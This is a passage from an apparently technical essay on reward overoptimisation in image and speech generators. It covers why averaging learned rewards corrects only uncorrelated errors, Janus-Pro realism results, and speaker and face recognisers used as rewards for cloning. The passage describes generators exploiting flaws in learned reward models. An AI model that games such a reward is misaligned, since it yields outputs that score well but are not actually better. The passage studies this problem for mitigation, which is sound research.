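With its selective penalty, GARDO achieved almost the full reward on both tasks and avoided most of the damage, but its HPSv3 score on arrangement was still below the untrained generator's. HPSv3 is also a learned model, so human ratings would make these results stronger.

### Why combining rewards helps only in part

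Averaging several rewards reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. Suppose each reward is the sum of true quality and an error, both with variance 1, and the errors of any two rewards have a correlation of 0.5. By the selection formula, half of the gain from picking high scores is real with one reward. With four rewards the share rises to 62%, and adding more can never raise it above 67%. If the errors were independent, four rewards would bring it to 80%.

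Hong and colleagues' results fit this picture. On the larger version of Janus-Pro, training on HPS alone lowered realism, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.547 to 0.475, and training on the detector alone lowered it to 0.517. Training on both raised it to 0.570, so the two rewards did correct each other to some extent. But neither reliably penalized malformed objects, and adding the reward for detecting them raised realism further, to 0.647. Even a combination of four existing rewards improved when they added it, from 0.593 to 0.645. (On the smaller version, which started at only 0.355, every reward raised realism.)

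An identity reward built from several recognisers has the same limitation, for example if they all neglect the jawline.

### What is easier to measure with biometrics

Gao and colleagues needed an artificial gold model, and Hong and colleagues needed pictures labelled by people, because there is no record of how helpful an answer is or how beautiful a picture is. There are records of who appears in a photograph or speaks in a recording, so researchers can measure how often a recogniser is wrong on real samples before using it as a reward.

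Several genuine samples of each person also provide a reference level. When a clone matches the prompt better than the speaker's own recordings do, as CosyVoice 3's English speech did after training, a developer has reason to suspect that the score is measuring something besides likeness. HPS has no such reference level, because nobody knows what score a beautiful picture should get. Speech quality has a partial one. Clean speech recordings score only about 3.2 on DNSMOS, so Klement and colleagues became suspicious of competing systems that scored above 3.5.

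These records establish whose voice is in a recording, but not how much two recordings sound alike. In Tang and Groh's study, 31% of the answers about two different real recordings of one speaker were "different", although the labels were correct.

Recognisers are also easier to compare with each other than rewards for taste are. If two recognisers disagree about whether two samples come from one person, at least one is wrong, whereas HPS and an object detector may both be right when they disagree about a picture, because they measure different things. Disagreement between recognisers is therefore a more direct sign of error, provided they are reasonably independent. However, all six speaker recognisers in Tang and Groh's study had trained on recordings from the same collection, VoxCeleb, and four used the same kind of margin loss as ArcFace.

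A selective penalty like GARDO's might therefore suit identity rewards well, with other recognisers' scores as the comparison. It could penalise outputs when one recogniser's score rises far above the others. It would not penalise a frozen face or a voice that copies its prompt too closely, because the recognisers would probably all score these highly.
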